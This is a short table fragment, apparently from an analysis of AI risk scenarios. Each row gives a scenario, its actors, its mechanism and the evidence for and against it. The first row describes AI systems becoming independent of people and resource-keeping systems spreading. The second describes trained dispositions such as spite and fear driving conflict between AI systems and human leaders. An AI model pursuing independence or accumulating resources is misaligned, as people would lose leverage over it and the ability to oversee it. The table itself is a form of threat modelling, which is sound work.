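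| People stop benefiting as AI becomes independent | People and AI systems | Loss of leverage, spread of uncaring systems | AI systems have stable goals, and those that keep more resources spread faster | AI goes on needing human work as it becomes more capable |
| Learned dispositions cause conflict | AI systems, human leaders | Spite, overconfidence, fear | Training and wording affect choices even when the payoffs stay the same | Agents with different training behave alike, and stop fighting once they can inspect and bind each other |
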